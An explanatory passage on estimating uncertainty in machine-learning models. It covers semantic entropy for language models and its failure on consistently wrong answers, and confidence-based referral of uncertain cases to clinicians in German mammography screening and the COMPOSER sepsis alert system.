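A language model gives a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, but the same answer can take many forms. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Kuhn and colleagues therefore introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect false statements. The program asks the model the same question several times and groups answers that imply each other, usually with a second model as the judge. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

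SE = −Σₖ p(Cₖ) log p(Cₖ),

where p(Cₖ) is the probability of meaning k. If the model's probabilities are not public, the share of answers in each group can replace them.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. A small model with half a billion weights answered D, with a token probability so close to 1 that its entropy was zero. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The answers' shares were 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy was 1.92 bits. This was above the chosen threshold of 1.34, so the program passed the question to a larger model, just as the clinic's rule passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The larger model answered B.

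The example also shows how much the measure depends on the sampling. A model that gave D a probability above 0.999 would almost never produce three other answers in five attempts, so the samples probably came from a more random setting or a different prompt.

Semantic entropy fails when a model is consistently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, with considerable overlap. Its AUC for detecting errors was 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92, but unlike semantic entropy, they must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

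Another drawback is that repeated sampling takes 5 to 10 times as much computation, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). The paper also describes a method that estimates the entropy from the model's internal state in one pass. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) replaced the judge with a standard clustering method, which performed nearly as well and made the groups easier to inspect.

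Semantic entropy has the same aim as Neal's work but does not use a posterior. All the answers come from one setting of the weights, so it measures the spread of that network's predictions. High entropy may reflect only aleatoric uncertainty, as for a fair coin toss. Low entropy does not prove that the network knows the answer, since another equally plausible setting of the weights might consistently give another answer.

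A user can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. The model generates this percentage as text, and it need not match how often the model would repeat the answer. The only way to tell how reliable it is is to check it like any other forecast. About 90% of the answers with a stated confidence of 90% should be correct. Good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another, as was found with temperature scaling on images.

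Bayesian fine-tuning, which improved calibration in the tests described earlier, is the closest of these methods to Neal's because it puts a distribution over weights. But methods such as Laplace-LoRA keep the original model fixed and average only over the added weights, so they are unlikely to reveal the confident errors that semantic entropy misses.

### Use in hospitals

Breast cancer screening in Germany now uses a rule that refers uncertain cases to radiologists. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) first simulated the rule on past mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. They used one threshold for examinations the AI confidently classified as normal and another for those it confidently classified as suspicious, and radiologists decided the cases in between.

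On data from two screening sites not used in training, the network alone found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women. A single radiologist did better, at 87.2% and 93.4%. Combining the two improved on the radiologist's rates by 2.6 and 1.0 percentage points, because the network classified only the cases where it was most reliable. The simulation of this combination assumed that radiologists would accept all of the network's confident assessments. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study.

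Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, then followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists still read every examination. The software marked 56.7% of examinations as normal and prompted a second look if a radiologist cleared one of the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. These prompts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations marked normal. Overall, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when using it.

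Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Some radiologists preferred to use it for examinations already marked normal. Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for this statistically, so the 17.6% increase in detection is less certain than the same result from a randomized trial.

Christian Leibig, who led the 2017 dropout study, also led the simulation and is an author of the German study. But Eisemann and colleagues describe the confidence measure as a score between 0 and 1, with thresholds set on past data, and do not mention averaging over weights. The referral idea was therefore put into practice, apparently without the Bayesian calculation that had accompanied it.

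Fixed thresholds can become unsuitable when the data change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a test of Google's mammography system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, in which the system's output did not affect care. The researchers found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold.

Conformal prediction is also in clinical use. COMPOSER, a network that warns nurses of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), uses it to compare each patient with its training cases. If a patient is too different from them, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" instead of raising an alarm. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, which introduced COMPOSER, identifies unfamiliar patients as a main reason such systems perform worse at new hospitals.

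Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues studied 6,217 sepsis patients seen at two San Diego emergency departments before and after the system was introduced (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024). Afterward, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted from the earlier period. That is 17% fewer deaths than predicted, or about 22 lives in five months. The study was not randomized, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. It also tested the whole alert system, so it can't show how much the "indeterminate" label contributed.

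Regulators have started to address how devices should present uncertainty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices on January 6, 2025, according to the industry site MedDeviceGuide. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, the FDA's expectations give manufacturers reason to consider displaying confidence levels and requiring users to check any result whose confidence is too low. An FDA agenda places final guidance on AI-enabled device software on its secondary "B-list".
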